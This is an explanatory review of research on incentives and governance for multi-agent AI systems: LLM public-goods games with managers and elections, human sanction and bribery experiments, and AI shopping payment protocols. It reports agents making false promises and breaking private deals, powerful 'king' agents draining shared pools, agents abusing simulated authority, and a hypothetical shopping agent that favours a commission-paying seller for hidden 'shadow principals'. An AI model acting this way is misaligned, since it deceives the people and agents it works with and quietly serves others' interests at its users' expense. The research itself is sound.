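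A fixed manager keeps the post for all 20 rounds, and a rotating manager holds it for one round at a time. With an elected manager, the group votes every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority.

The table shows some of the results for the six models. All have newer successors, which may behave differently. Cooperation is the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything, so giving 1 token counts as much as giving 20. Deals are private offers per 100 agent-rounds, where one agent-round is one agent playing one round. A false promise is a public statement that differs clearly from what the agent then contributes.

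| Model | Cooperation without talk or a manager, in two experiments | Cooperation with talk but no manager | Deals, unpaid → paid manager | False promises, open → anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 100% | 20.0 → 23.8 | 0% → 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 99.5% | 100% | 0 → 0 | 0% → 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 55.5% | 93% | 0 → 7.2 | 4.2% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 97% | 100% | 0 → 4.2 | 0% → 0% |
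| Grok 3 | 16%, 4.5% | 95% | 0 → 1.4 | 0% → 4.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0% | 62% | 12.0 → 26.0 | 21.4% → 21.7% |

Grok showed the most striking difference between groups with and without a manager, with cooperation at 100% and 16% respectively. The manager may account for only about 5 points of that difference, because the groups with a manager could also talk, the 16% groups couldn't, and talk alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95%. Qwen reached 56 to 76% with a manager, depending on how the group chose it, compared with 62% with talk alone. In another experiment, Qwen groups with an elected manager reached 88.5% when the agents didn't know whether the other players were human, and 96.5% when told that they were.

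Small differences in these results mean little because each setup had at most five trials, and some had only two. Seyedin and colleagues report averages without any measure of how much the trials varied. They appear to have varied a lot, since the table lists Gemini's cooperation as 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another under the same conditions.

### Playing without a manager

A fairer test compares only groups that can talk. Seyedin and colleagues formed six mixed groups, each containing five of the six models. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99 to 100% in every group. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five groups that contained Qwen, and 0.5 points lower in the group that didn't. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, the two models drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20.

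A group's need for a manager also depends on its other members, not just on the number of agents inclined to defect. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing, and cooperation stayed at 99.5% without a manager. But in the mixed group that included Qwen but not Grok, cooperation fell by 13.5 points.

Groups without a manager earned moderately less than groups with one. Average contributions ranged from 12.5 to 18.2 tokens without a manager and from about 14.9 to 19.9 with one. Earnings before punishments and rewards were therefore 27.5 to 30.9 tokens per agent per round without a manager and 28.9 to 31.9 with one. The groups without a manager had never had one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a group loses a manager it has come to rely on.

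In another test, a fixed manager supervised four workers that ran on a different model. Claude and Grok workers cooperated 100% of the time under every manager tested, including Claude workers under a Qwen manager. Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' model determines cooperation, not the manager's.

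It is unclear whether another model's manager helped the Qwen workers, because all-Qwen groups with a manager ranged from 56% to 96.5%. But the manager did affect how much workers gave. Claude workers contributed an average of 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Grok manager. None of the managers in this test spent anything on punishments or rewards. The workers may have responded to the threat of punishment, as Baumann's agents did once the planner had trained them, or simply to what the manager told them.

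### Competing for the post

Seyedin and colleagues then paid the elected manager a salary of 5 tokens a round. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no private deals before, began to offer them. Claude and Qwen, which already made deals, made more, while GPT-4o still made none. When the manager had to pay 3 tokens a round to hold the post, deal-making declined.

Part of the increase may be ordinary coordination rather than offers to trade votes for rewards, which is how Seyedin and colleagues describe these deals. Their published examples from Qwen and Gemini only propose that both agents contribute the same amount, and no human checked how the software had sorted the messages. Of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end, agents kept only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

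Secrecy had a smaller effect. When agents could no longer see who had punished whom, or why, false promises rose from zero to between 2% and 4.3% for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok. Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises with or without this information. GPT-4o-mini converted vague promises into numbers, and it could treat general enthusiasm for cooperation as a promise of 17.5 tokens, so an agent that then gave 10 would count as deceptive. With rates this low, a few such errors could account for much of the change.

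### Elections that keep the same manager

Groups that ran on a single model held 27 elections and never replaced the manager. Groups that mixed models replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, each time from Claude to Grok or the reverse.

The incumbents often won without broad support. If an incumbent gets its own vote and one other, and the remaining three agents vote for three different challengers, the incumbent wins with two votes out of five. A single challenger backed by all three would have won. A runoff between the two leading candidates would reduce the incumbent's advantage, but Seyedin and colleagues used only a single round.

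Keeping the same manager isn't necessarily a failure. In a single-model group, every candidate is a copy of the incumbent, so voters have little to gain from a change. The mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly. For every model, groups with an elected or rotating manager also earned within 10% of what groups with a fixed manager earned.

Elections matter more when the candidates differ. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents elect leaders while harvesting a shared resource that could run out. The candidates' instructions gave them personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. The winner's plan guided the group but was not binding. Voters mostly chose group-oriented candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

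Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders. But the average for fixed leaders includes some very bad ones, and elected leaders did worse than the best. When GPT-4o agents were told to be truthful, groups harvested about 221 units under a fixed leader who valued the group's reward as well as its own, 179 under elected leaders and 101 under a fixed competitive leader. The groups with elections also contained four agents with assigned personalities, which could explain some of the difference.

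An elected leader who controls the money can exploit a minority. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents elect one of themselves each year to set taxes. In a run with three agents, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The same agent lost every time even though the post changed hands, so a high turnover of leaders is weak evidence that they answer to everyone.

### When the powerful agent can take more

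In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), the most powerful agent can take from the pool for itself, unlike the manager in the Hierarchical Game. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. Each agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool.

Three agents can each take at most $30 per round from a shared pool. The fourth chooses after seeing what the others took. It is either a "boss", with the same $30 limit, or a "king", which can take everything that remains. Borah used eleven models to compare these groups with groups of equals. The share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equals, and 72.7% lower with a king. It was 87.3% lower when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

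A king that empties the pool usually hurts itself too. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each. If the king takes the remaining $75, it earns 25 points and the pool is gone. If it takes $15, it earns 20 points and the pool refills, so it can earn another 20 in the next round. When Borah put this kind of choice to six of the models as a separate question, they chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time, but most of them destroyed the pool when they played the king.

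Giving a powerful agent a stake in the group's future may therefore not restrain it. A firm limit worked better for some models. GPT-5, for example, preserved the pool in all five runs as a boss and in none as a king. The king controls a resource, not the other agents' incentives, but a planner that can keep the fines it imposes would face a similar temptation.

The division of authority made a large difference in another simulation. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three simplified systems of government. A separate language model then searched the transcripts for rule-breaking and abuse of power. With GPT-5 mini, it found at least one instance in 30% of runs under the system with the most distributed authority and collective oversight, compared with 75% and 87.5% under the other two.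 With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 10%, 80% and 40%.

But the two largest Qwen 3.5 models in the study failed in every run under all three systems. Dividing authority may not help if every agent that shares it will abuse it. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the study can't show which safeguard made the difference.

### Rules from the agents and rules from outside

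Instead of choosing someone to apply the rules, agents can write the rules together. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compare this with rules that an outside program develops in advance. Both methods start from a blank constitution, meaning a list of written instructions that every agent sees. Six agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, play in one of three settings:

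- a grid where two teams collect materials for building projects
- a public goods game in which a pool grows by half before the agents share it
- a market where agents trade resources they need for private goals

Every ten turns, an Overseer removes the agent that has done worst. In the deliberation condition, each agent can also propose up to two changes to the constitution every ten turns, and a majority vote decides which ones pass. The agents don't debate the proposals first.

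The outside program uses a method from an earlier study, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). A language model proposes changes to a constitution, a simulation scores each version, and the program builds on the best ones for 30 iterations. The agents then receive the finished constitution and can't change it. In the earlier study's grid world, the evolved constitution scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt.

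The score in both studies is

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

where *P* is productivity, *V* is the share of agents that survive and *C* is conflict, each between 0 and 1. If the result is negative, the score is zero. The table shows the average over ten runs. The last two rows repeat the public goods game with a less productive pool and the same evolved constitution.

| Setting | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
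|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Evolved rules did best in the grid world and the original public goods game, but neither evolution nor deliberation helped with trading. The evolved constitution for public goods requires agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round. When the pool shrinks by a quarter instead of growing, agents who all follow this rule get back 7.5 tokens each, less than the 10 they would have if they all kept their tokens. The deliberating agents scored highest in this version of the game because they knew about the change and could write rules to suit it.

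The researchers chose what the score measures, and that choice affects which rules look good. The 80-turn grid world has enough eliminations to remove all six agents, and none survived in any condition. The evolved constitution still scored 0.458, because the agents had completed about 92% of their projects by then. The program that wrote the rules optimized for this score, which the agents had no part in choosing.

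### Penalties that nobody carried out

The deliberating agents wrote penalties in 29 of 30 runs. One public goods constitution required each agent to contribute at least 1% of its wealth and stated that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. But the simulation had no program to carry out the deduction or any other rule the agents wrote. The Overseer only removed the agent with the worst result. Agents read about the penalty and then decided whether to comply.

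No deliberating group adopted a rule asking agents to pay to punish one another. The evolved constitution for public goods had such a rule, under which each agent spends 1 token to take 3 from someone who contributed less than the maximum. Almost every deliberating group was willing to write penalties as long as someone else imposed them. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that groups are reluctant to punish their own members. But the game's instructions described an Overseer that tracks results and eliminates agents, so the agents may have assumed that it would enforce their rules too.

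The two methods also started with different information. The instructions for the outside program listed the punishment option and gave the exact scoring formula, while the instructions for drafting amendments did neither, although agents in the public goods game knew from playing it that they could punish. The trading game had no punishment action, so zero out of 30 overstates how often agents passed up the chance.

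Another possible explanation is fear of retaliation, which prevents mutual punishment in Ferreira and Li's model. In Teo's experiments, however, the punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next. Those agents ran on older Qwen models, so this is only indirect evidence about GPT-OSS-120B.

Punishment probably explains little of the difference in scores. The agents spent nothing on it in any of the public goods runs, including those with the evolved rule. Either the threat of punishment was enough to make them contribute, or they simply obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Running the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would help separate these explanations.

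### Laws that execute themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) has agents write their laws as short Python programs. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round to survive. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and any law that passes runs automatically every round, which avoids unenforced penalties.

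When the lake could feed everyone, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving was 75% with self-government and 52.5% without it. The difference could be chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could feed only four agents, the share was 2.5% with self-government and zero without it.

The groups in the second case needed either savings or fewer members. Agents often drafted laws to remove members but seldom passed them. Rehm therefore let one agent enact laws without a vote, and the share of successful runs rose to 15%, though this too could be chance. Groups that kept voting succeeded in 27.5% of runs when the agents could reason at length or started with a shared reserve of 100 units. The software also prevented the single ruler from being removed under its own laws.

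The votes depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Before each vote, the software tested the law and listed its immediate effects. Rehm varied only the timing of one law that removes an agent. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would remove at once, and 54.7% when the removal would come later and the list of effects didn't mention it. The difference remained when the ballot showed the full program, and most voters described the removal in their own words. An agent trying to expel a rival could therefore improve its chances by writing a short delay into the law.

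## Experiments with people

Most of the simulated agents had no way to refuse an incentive, but people can hold back effort, leave, or pay to punish someone who has annoyed them. Experiments with people can therefore test whether an incentive scheme still works when participants resist it.

### A planner trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to divide the returns of an investment game in whatever way won the most votes. In each round, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. One player, the "head", gets 10 coins a round. The other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. A referee then divides the fund but can't create or destroy coins.

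The network competed against three rules based on familiar political positions. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the head contributes 5 of its 10 coins, and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it as follows.

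| Rule | Head, who put in 5 | Each other player, who put in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in the example loses half of what it contributed, and real head players contributed less when the others had fewer coins.

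Koster and colleagues searched for a better rule in four steps.

1. They used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train virtual players that contributed as people did.
2. They had the virtual players vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their starting coins, since this best predicted how people voted.
3. A network acted as referee for the virtual players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes.
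4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the network's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

| Rival | Vote share for the network's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Network trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
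| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The network narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, where the head had 10 coins and the others had 2 or 4, the network's share was 47.4%, which isn't reliably different from a tie.

The winning rule also pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It combines redistribution with a penalty for free-riding. The human referees, who earned £2 per vote, were less willing to give the head player a low payout. They also gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

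The network trained on self-interested players failed because, in unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The head, the richest player, soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. The head was outvoted but could still keep its coins, which limited how far a vote-seeking referee could exploit it.

### Who chose the objective

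Koster and colleagues argue that their method frees AI researchers from having to choose a goal for each problem, but they still chose popularity as the goal, with one vote per player. This is as much a choice of objective as setting the weights in a planner's welfare function.

They acknowledge that training to win votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They consider this less serious in this game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and suggest that anyone using the method more generally add protections for minorities to the objective.

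Each rule's chance of governing the final bonus rounds equalled its share of the votes, so a player outvoted three to one still had a 25% chance of getting the rule they wanted. This gave players no reason to vote strategically, but under majority rule the outvoted player would have had no chance.

Koster and colleagues also state that their results don't support "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to design policies, and elected people could then decide whether to implement them. The players didn't know whether the referee was a human or a machine, so their votes don't show that they would knowingly have accepted a machine.

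### A planner trained to raise earnings

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), changed the objective from votes to the players' total earnings. A planner controls a pool of 200 units. In each round, it allocates units to four players, who decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. The game ends if the pool runs out.

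Simple rules did badly over 40 rounds. When the planner divided the pool equally, only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active. When it gave players shares in proportion to what they had just returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and could never recover. Under this rule, 60% of games reached the end, but none did so with all four players still active.

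The trained planner generated about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule and divided them more equally. When players returned nothing, it usually excluded them for only one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. Just over a third of its games ended with all four players active, compared with 30% under a fixed mixture of the equal and proportional rules, so its main advantage over the mixture was higher earnings.

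Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple formula that imitated the planner. The formula divides a share (*R*/200)²² of the pool equally, where *R* is the pool's current size, and divides the rest in proportion to what each player returned. With 180 units in the pool, it divides about 10% equally, and with 195 units about 57%. The formula did as well as the original planner. A retrained planner later earned the players more than the formula, but with greater inequality.

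The players still clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play with it again. A designer who maximised earnings would therefore choose a different planner from one who maximised approval. But part of the preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but told players only the trained planner's goal.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this kind of planner to a network in which every participant is also a local resource pool. The planner can allocate resources but can't directly control anyone's strategy.

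### Moving to the group with punishment

People can also run sanctions without a planner, and sometimes choose to live under them. In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted for language models. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a detailed account.

Eighty-four people played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. As in the language-model version, each player chose a community with or without sanctions every round, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute.

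| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share of people, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | Near 0 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |

Joining the community with sanctions seemed a bad choice at first, because free-riders earned 30.2 tokens there in the first round and 49.7 in the community without sanctions. But about 13% of all participants joined the community with sanctions at once, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to punish people who gave little. From the fifth round on, high contributors there earned more than free-riders in the other community. Most newcomers began punishing as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving the punishing to others.

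Rewards were much less effective. In a follow-up experiment, a community that could only punish did as well as the original, while cooperation declined in one that could only reward. Gürerk suggests that cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating. In another experiment, team leaders could choose between rewards and punishments. Almost all started with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishments, and cooperation broke down completely in teams that used rewards.

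The migration result has held up fairly well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all the replication criteria in five of the laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage was too small to rule out chance. The study did not include a community with a central authority, so it can't show whether people would have preferred one.

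The design also made revenge difficult. The software shuffled the list of players every round, so someone who had been punished couldn't find the punisher later. Peer sanctions might work less well among agents with permanent names and long memories.

Under other conditions, punishment can lower welfare. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) reports a study with 7,100 participants that varied 14 features of these games across 360 conditions. The effect of punishment ranged from a 44% decrease in welfare to a 43% increase.

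Groups may also fail to vote for sanctions when they need them most. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, groups of uncooperative people earned far more under strong penalties than under weak ones, and they gained more from strong penalties than cooperative groups did. Yet their members tended not to vote for strong penalties.

### A leader who can take bribes

Giving one person the power to punish avoids both revenge between peers and the temptation to let others pay for enforcement, but it also gives people a reason to bribe that person. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) presents a 2017 experiment by Muthukrishna and three co-authors that measured the damage from such bribery.

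The 274 participants, all in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. They had 10 points a round and could contribute to a common pool. The computer picked a new leader at random each round, so leaders had no position to keep, unlike the language-model managers in Seyedin and colleagues' elections. Leaders punished players using a fixed tax, and they couldn't profit by saving it because any unspent tax disappeared.

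In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing. Depending on the group, each point in the pool returned either 0.3 or 0.6 points to every player, and each tax point spent on punishment removed either 1 or 3 points from its target.

A leader gains 0.3 or 0.6 points when a player contributes 1 point to the pool, but a full point when the player offers it as a bribe. A self-interested leader would therefore rather punish players for not paying bribes than for not contributing, and the threat is more effective when the punishment is stronger. The results fit this reasoning. Average contributions fell by 25%, or 1.4 points, when bribery was possible, and the odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. In the low-return groups, strong leaders raised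 contributions when bribery was impossible and lowered them when it was possible.

The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Partial transparency showed players how much the leader had contributed. Full transparency also showed, without names, every contribution, every bribe and what the leader did in response. The table converts the study's standardised effects into approximate points per player. The last two columns show changes from the ordinary bribery game.

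| Return from the pool and leader's power | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of partial transparency | Effect of full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Low return, strong leader | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| High return, weak leader | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| High return, strong leader | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full transparency nearly undid the damage in low-return groups with strong leaders. In low-return groups with weak leaders, it had no effect, and partial transparency made matters worse. Weak leaders could do little to make people contribute, so when the others saw a leader's own small contribution, they mainly learned that contributing wasn't normal. Muthukrishna argues that in such a setting, people learn from transparency how large a bribe to pay rather than whether they should pay one.

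A third measure forced leaders to put all 10 of their points into the pool, to give them a stake in its success. This could backfire in the same setting, because weak leaders used bribes to recover their contributions. The researchers are cautious about this result because one player's full contribution has an unusually large effect in a small group.

Paying people to punish can reduce cooperation even without bribes. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that people contributed less to others after being punished by someone who was paid to do it. The payment made it harder to read the punishment as a sign of disapproval. Groups didn't anticipate this and chose to pay for severe punishment, which reduced their welfare.

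### What carries over to AI agents

The bribery result probably carries over best to AI agents because it depends mainly on the relative size of the payoffs. Any manager that maximises its own reward will prefer 1 point from a bribe to 0.3 points from the pool. Scruples may have held back some human leaders, but a simple learning agent has none unless its designer adds them.

The effect that Alam and Rai found is less likely to apply to simple learners, because it depends on what people infer about a punisher's motives. The agents trained by Baumann and colleagues, for example, responded only to the size of the fine. Language models may fall in between, since they can read an explanation of who gets paid.

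Koster and colleagues' 2022 experiments compared a network trained on virtual players that maximised their own returns with one trained on imitations of people. The two did about equally well with real people when all players had 10 coins, but the first did worse when the coins were unequal. Simulations with self-interested agents may therefore be a reasonable guide to people who start out equal, but a poor guide when some start with much more than others.

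The sanctioning experiment is harder to transfer to AI agents, even when the outcomes look alike. People who chose sanctions contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, about as much as the Llama agents that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested. But people used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model used more than 0.88 punishments per reward. Llama agents kept cooperating while rewarding more than they punished, although cooperation declined among people who could only reward. A designer who copied the human rules would rely on punishments that the models might rarely use.

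Participants also have to be given the freedom to leave or hold back. The biased planner in the earlier example could push player 2 down to 0 points only because player 2 couldn't return to the original game. The people in Gürerk's experiment could leave in every round. This didn't undermine the sanctions because contributions in the other community collapsed, leaving free-riders there with nobody to exploit. If free-riding agents could always find new partners who contributed, they could use the same freedom to escape the sanctions for good.

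## Who holds control in deployed systems

In the experiments, researchers decided who could leave and made sure every payment went through. In deployed systems, companies usually have this control, and governments occasionally do. Shopping is the most developed example. When an AI agent spends its user's money, the purchase is a simple contract with a seller, and somebody has to approve the payment, settle disputes and decide which agents may take part.

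### Three ways for an agent to pay

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user approve a purchase in advance. Suppose a user wants running shoes for up to $100 and won't be there when the agent finds a pair. Under version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a statement of what it may buy and how much it may spend.
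2. A "trusted surface" shows the mandate to the user and collects a signature. This is a screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
3. The agent chooses a $90 pair, and the seller sends it a signed record of the order.
4. The agent signs a final mandate for that order. The seller and the company that holds the user's payment details each check it against the user's limits.
5. That company releases a payment credential, the seller's processor takes the money, and the agent gets signed receipts.

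AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so these checks don't rely on its honesty. But users must still trust whoever performs the checks, and one company can play several or all of the roles. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the trusted surface can be part of the shopping agent's own app, and the agent can supply the stored payment methods. A single company could then write the agent, show the user what to approve and store the card details, so that only the checks on the seller's side would be independent of that company.

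The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) comes from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. The agent fills a cart, and the seller replies with the current total. The agent then passes on a payment token, which the seller charges through its own payment provider. The seller remains the merchant of record, the business responsible for the sale. Stripe's documentation also describes a way for sellers to report deliveries and refunds to the agent.

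The crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402 in 2025 for smaller purchases, such as a single page of data. The name comes from the web status code 402, "payment required". The seller's server answers a request with a price. The agent signs a transfer of a stablecoin, a token that tracks the dollar, and repeats the request. The server can check and submit the transfer itself or have a company called a facilitator do it. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so a facilitator can refuse to process the payment but can't redirect it.

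### Who writes the standards

In April 2026, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its login standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

Several companies now share the power to propose rules, but they aren't neutral. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment rules, and both companies earn money from card payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, which works on how services recognise an agent and confirm that a user authorised it.

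According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's repository, OpenAI and Stripe govern the protocol jointly and will broaden its governance later. *ACP*, a guide by the software vendor xpay, also lists Meta as a founding maintainer, so the membership may have changed or the guide may be wrong. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare announced a foundation for x402 in September 2025.

The same companies appear on several of these bodies. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers catalogues and orders. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) reported that the protocol's council includes Google, Shopify and now Stripe, which also governs ACP. Shared membership makes it harder for one company to rewrite the rules alone, but it gives less protection against changes that suit all the large companies and hurt small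 sellers or users.

The table shows who holds the main powers under each protocol.

| Power | AP2 | ACP | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the standard | FIDO Alliance | OpenAI and Stripe | Coinbase at first, with a foundation announced in 2025 |
| Authorising a payment | The user, directly or through signed limits | The buyer, whose agent passes on a payment token | Whoever controls the agent's signing key |
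| Reversing a payment | Whoever runs the payment method | The seller, or the card's bank in a dispute | Only the seller, by sending the money back |
| Ranking sellers | The shopping agent's provider | The assistant's provider, such as OpenAI | The agent's provider, or whoever runs a directory |
| Taking fees | Payment companies | Payment companies, and the assistant's provider if it charges | The blockchain, and sometimes the facilitator |
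| Excluding an agent | Sellers and payment companies | Sellers and payment companies | Sellers, facilitators and the stablecoin's issuer |

When a purchase goes wrong, AP2's signed records can prove what the user approved and what the seller promised. Like a smart contract, they cannot prove whether the seller delivered the goods. AP2 leaves disputes to others. If the user paid by card, the bank and the card network decide, as they did before agents existed.

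An x402 payment has no such judge. If the seller keeps the money, the buyer can't reverse the payment within the protocol. This protects sellers from false complaints and puts the risk of fraud on buyers. A central party still has some control, because Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address. A freeze doesn't return stolen tokens to the victim, and it stops an honest agent whose tokens are frozen from paying anyone in USDC.

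### The power to choose the seller

Even with an open payment standard, somebody still decides which seller the agent buys from. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project for agent standards, published an argument that the shared protocol layer shouldn't become "another toll road". Open governance can prevent a company from charging for use of the payment format, but not from charging sellers for a place near the top of the results.

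OpenAI has shown that these powers can be separated. Its first Instant Checkout let users complete purchases inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that this had been too inflexible for sellers and said they could use their own checkouts. At the same time, it extended ACP so that sellers could send it their product lists and promotions. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large retailers had already joined. OpenAI thus returned much of the payment process to sellers while expanding its role in choosing which products to show.

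Ranking belongs in the incentive layer because it changes what sellers earn. A shop that cuts its price gains nothing if the agent never considers that shop. Whoever decides what counts as the "best" product sets an objective for every seller that wants to be found.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties whose interests an agent serves without its user knowing. They could include the agent's developer, a platform or an advertiser. A purchase biased in favor of such a party could still pass every check in the payment protocol.

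Suppose a user authorises up to $60 for a charger. One shop sells it for $50. Another sells the same charger for $54 and pays the agent's provider a $6 commission. If the agent buys from the second shop, the user pays $4 more and the provider earns $6. AP2 can detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, but this agent has followed them. The price is within the mandate, the order matches the signatures, and the receipts are genuine.

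An auditor could test whether commissions influence an agent's purchases by offering it identical products and changing only which seller pays a commission. A single suspicious purchase is weak evidence, since the agent might have predicted faster delivery from that seller or made a mistake.

The effect on the market depends on whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that mistakes needn't distort prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. They could distort prices if many agents favour the same marketplace or the same third party manipulates them. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), so even a slight bias in its recommendations could affect many sellers. But biased recommendations don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite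 a model in which an AI recommends products strategically to lower a monopolist's price.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, initially for Pro subscribers in the US. Before each purchase, the user checks the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The user can therefore veto any payment, although the agent still decides which options to present. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real one.

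According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, OpenAI isn't taking a cut of these purchases for now, which removes one reason to favour particular sellers. OpenAI also expects that users will eventually let agents buy without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or time. Users would then approve the limits instead of each purchase, so the agent's choice of seller would matter more.

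### Who can shut an agent out

A seller can refuse an agent's purchase even if the user trusts the agent, OpenAI builds the wallet, and the card networks approve the payment. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. Other sites may block agents by accident because their fraud systems treat automated purchases as suspicious.

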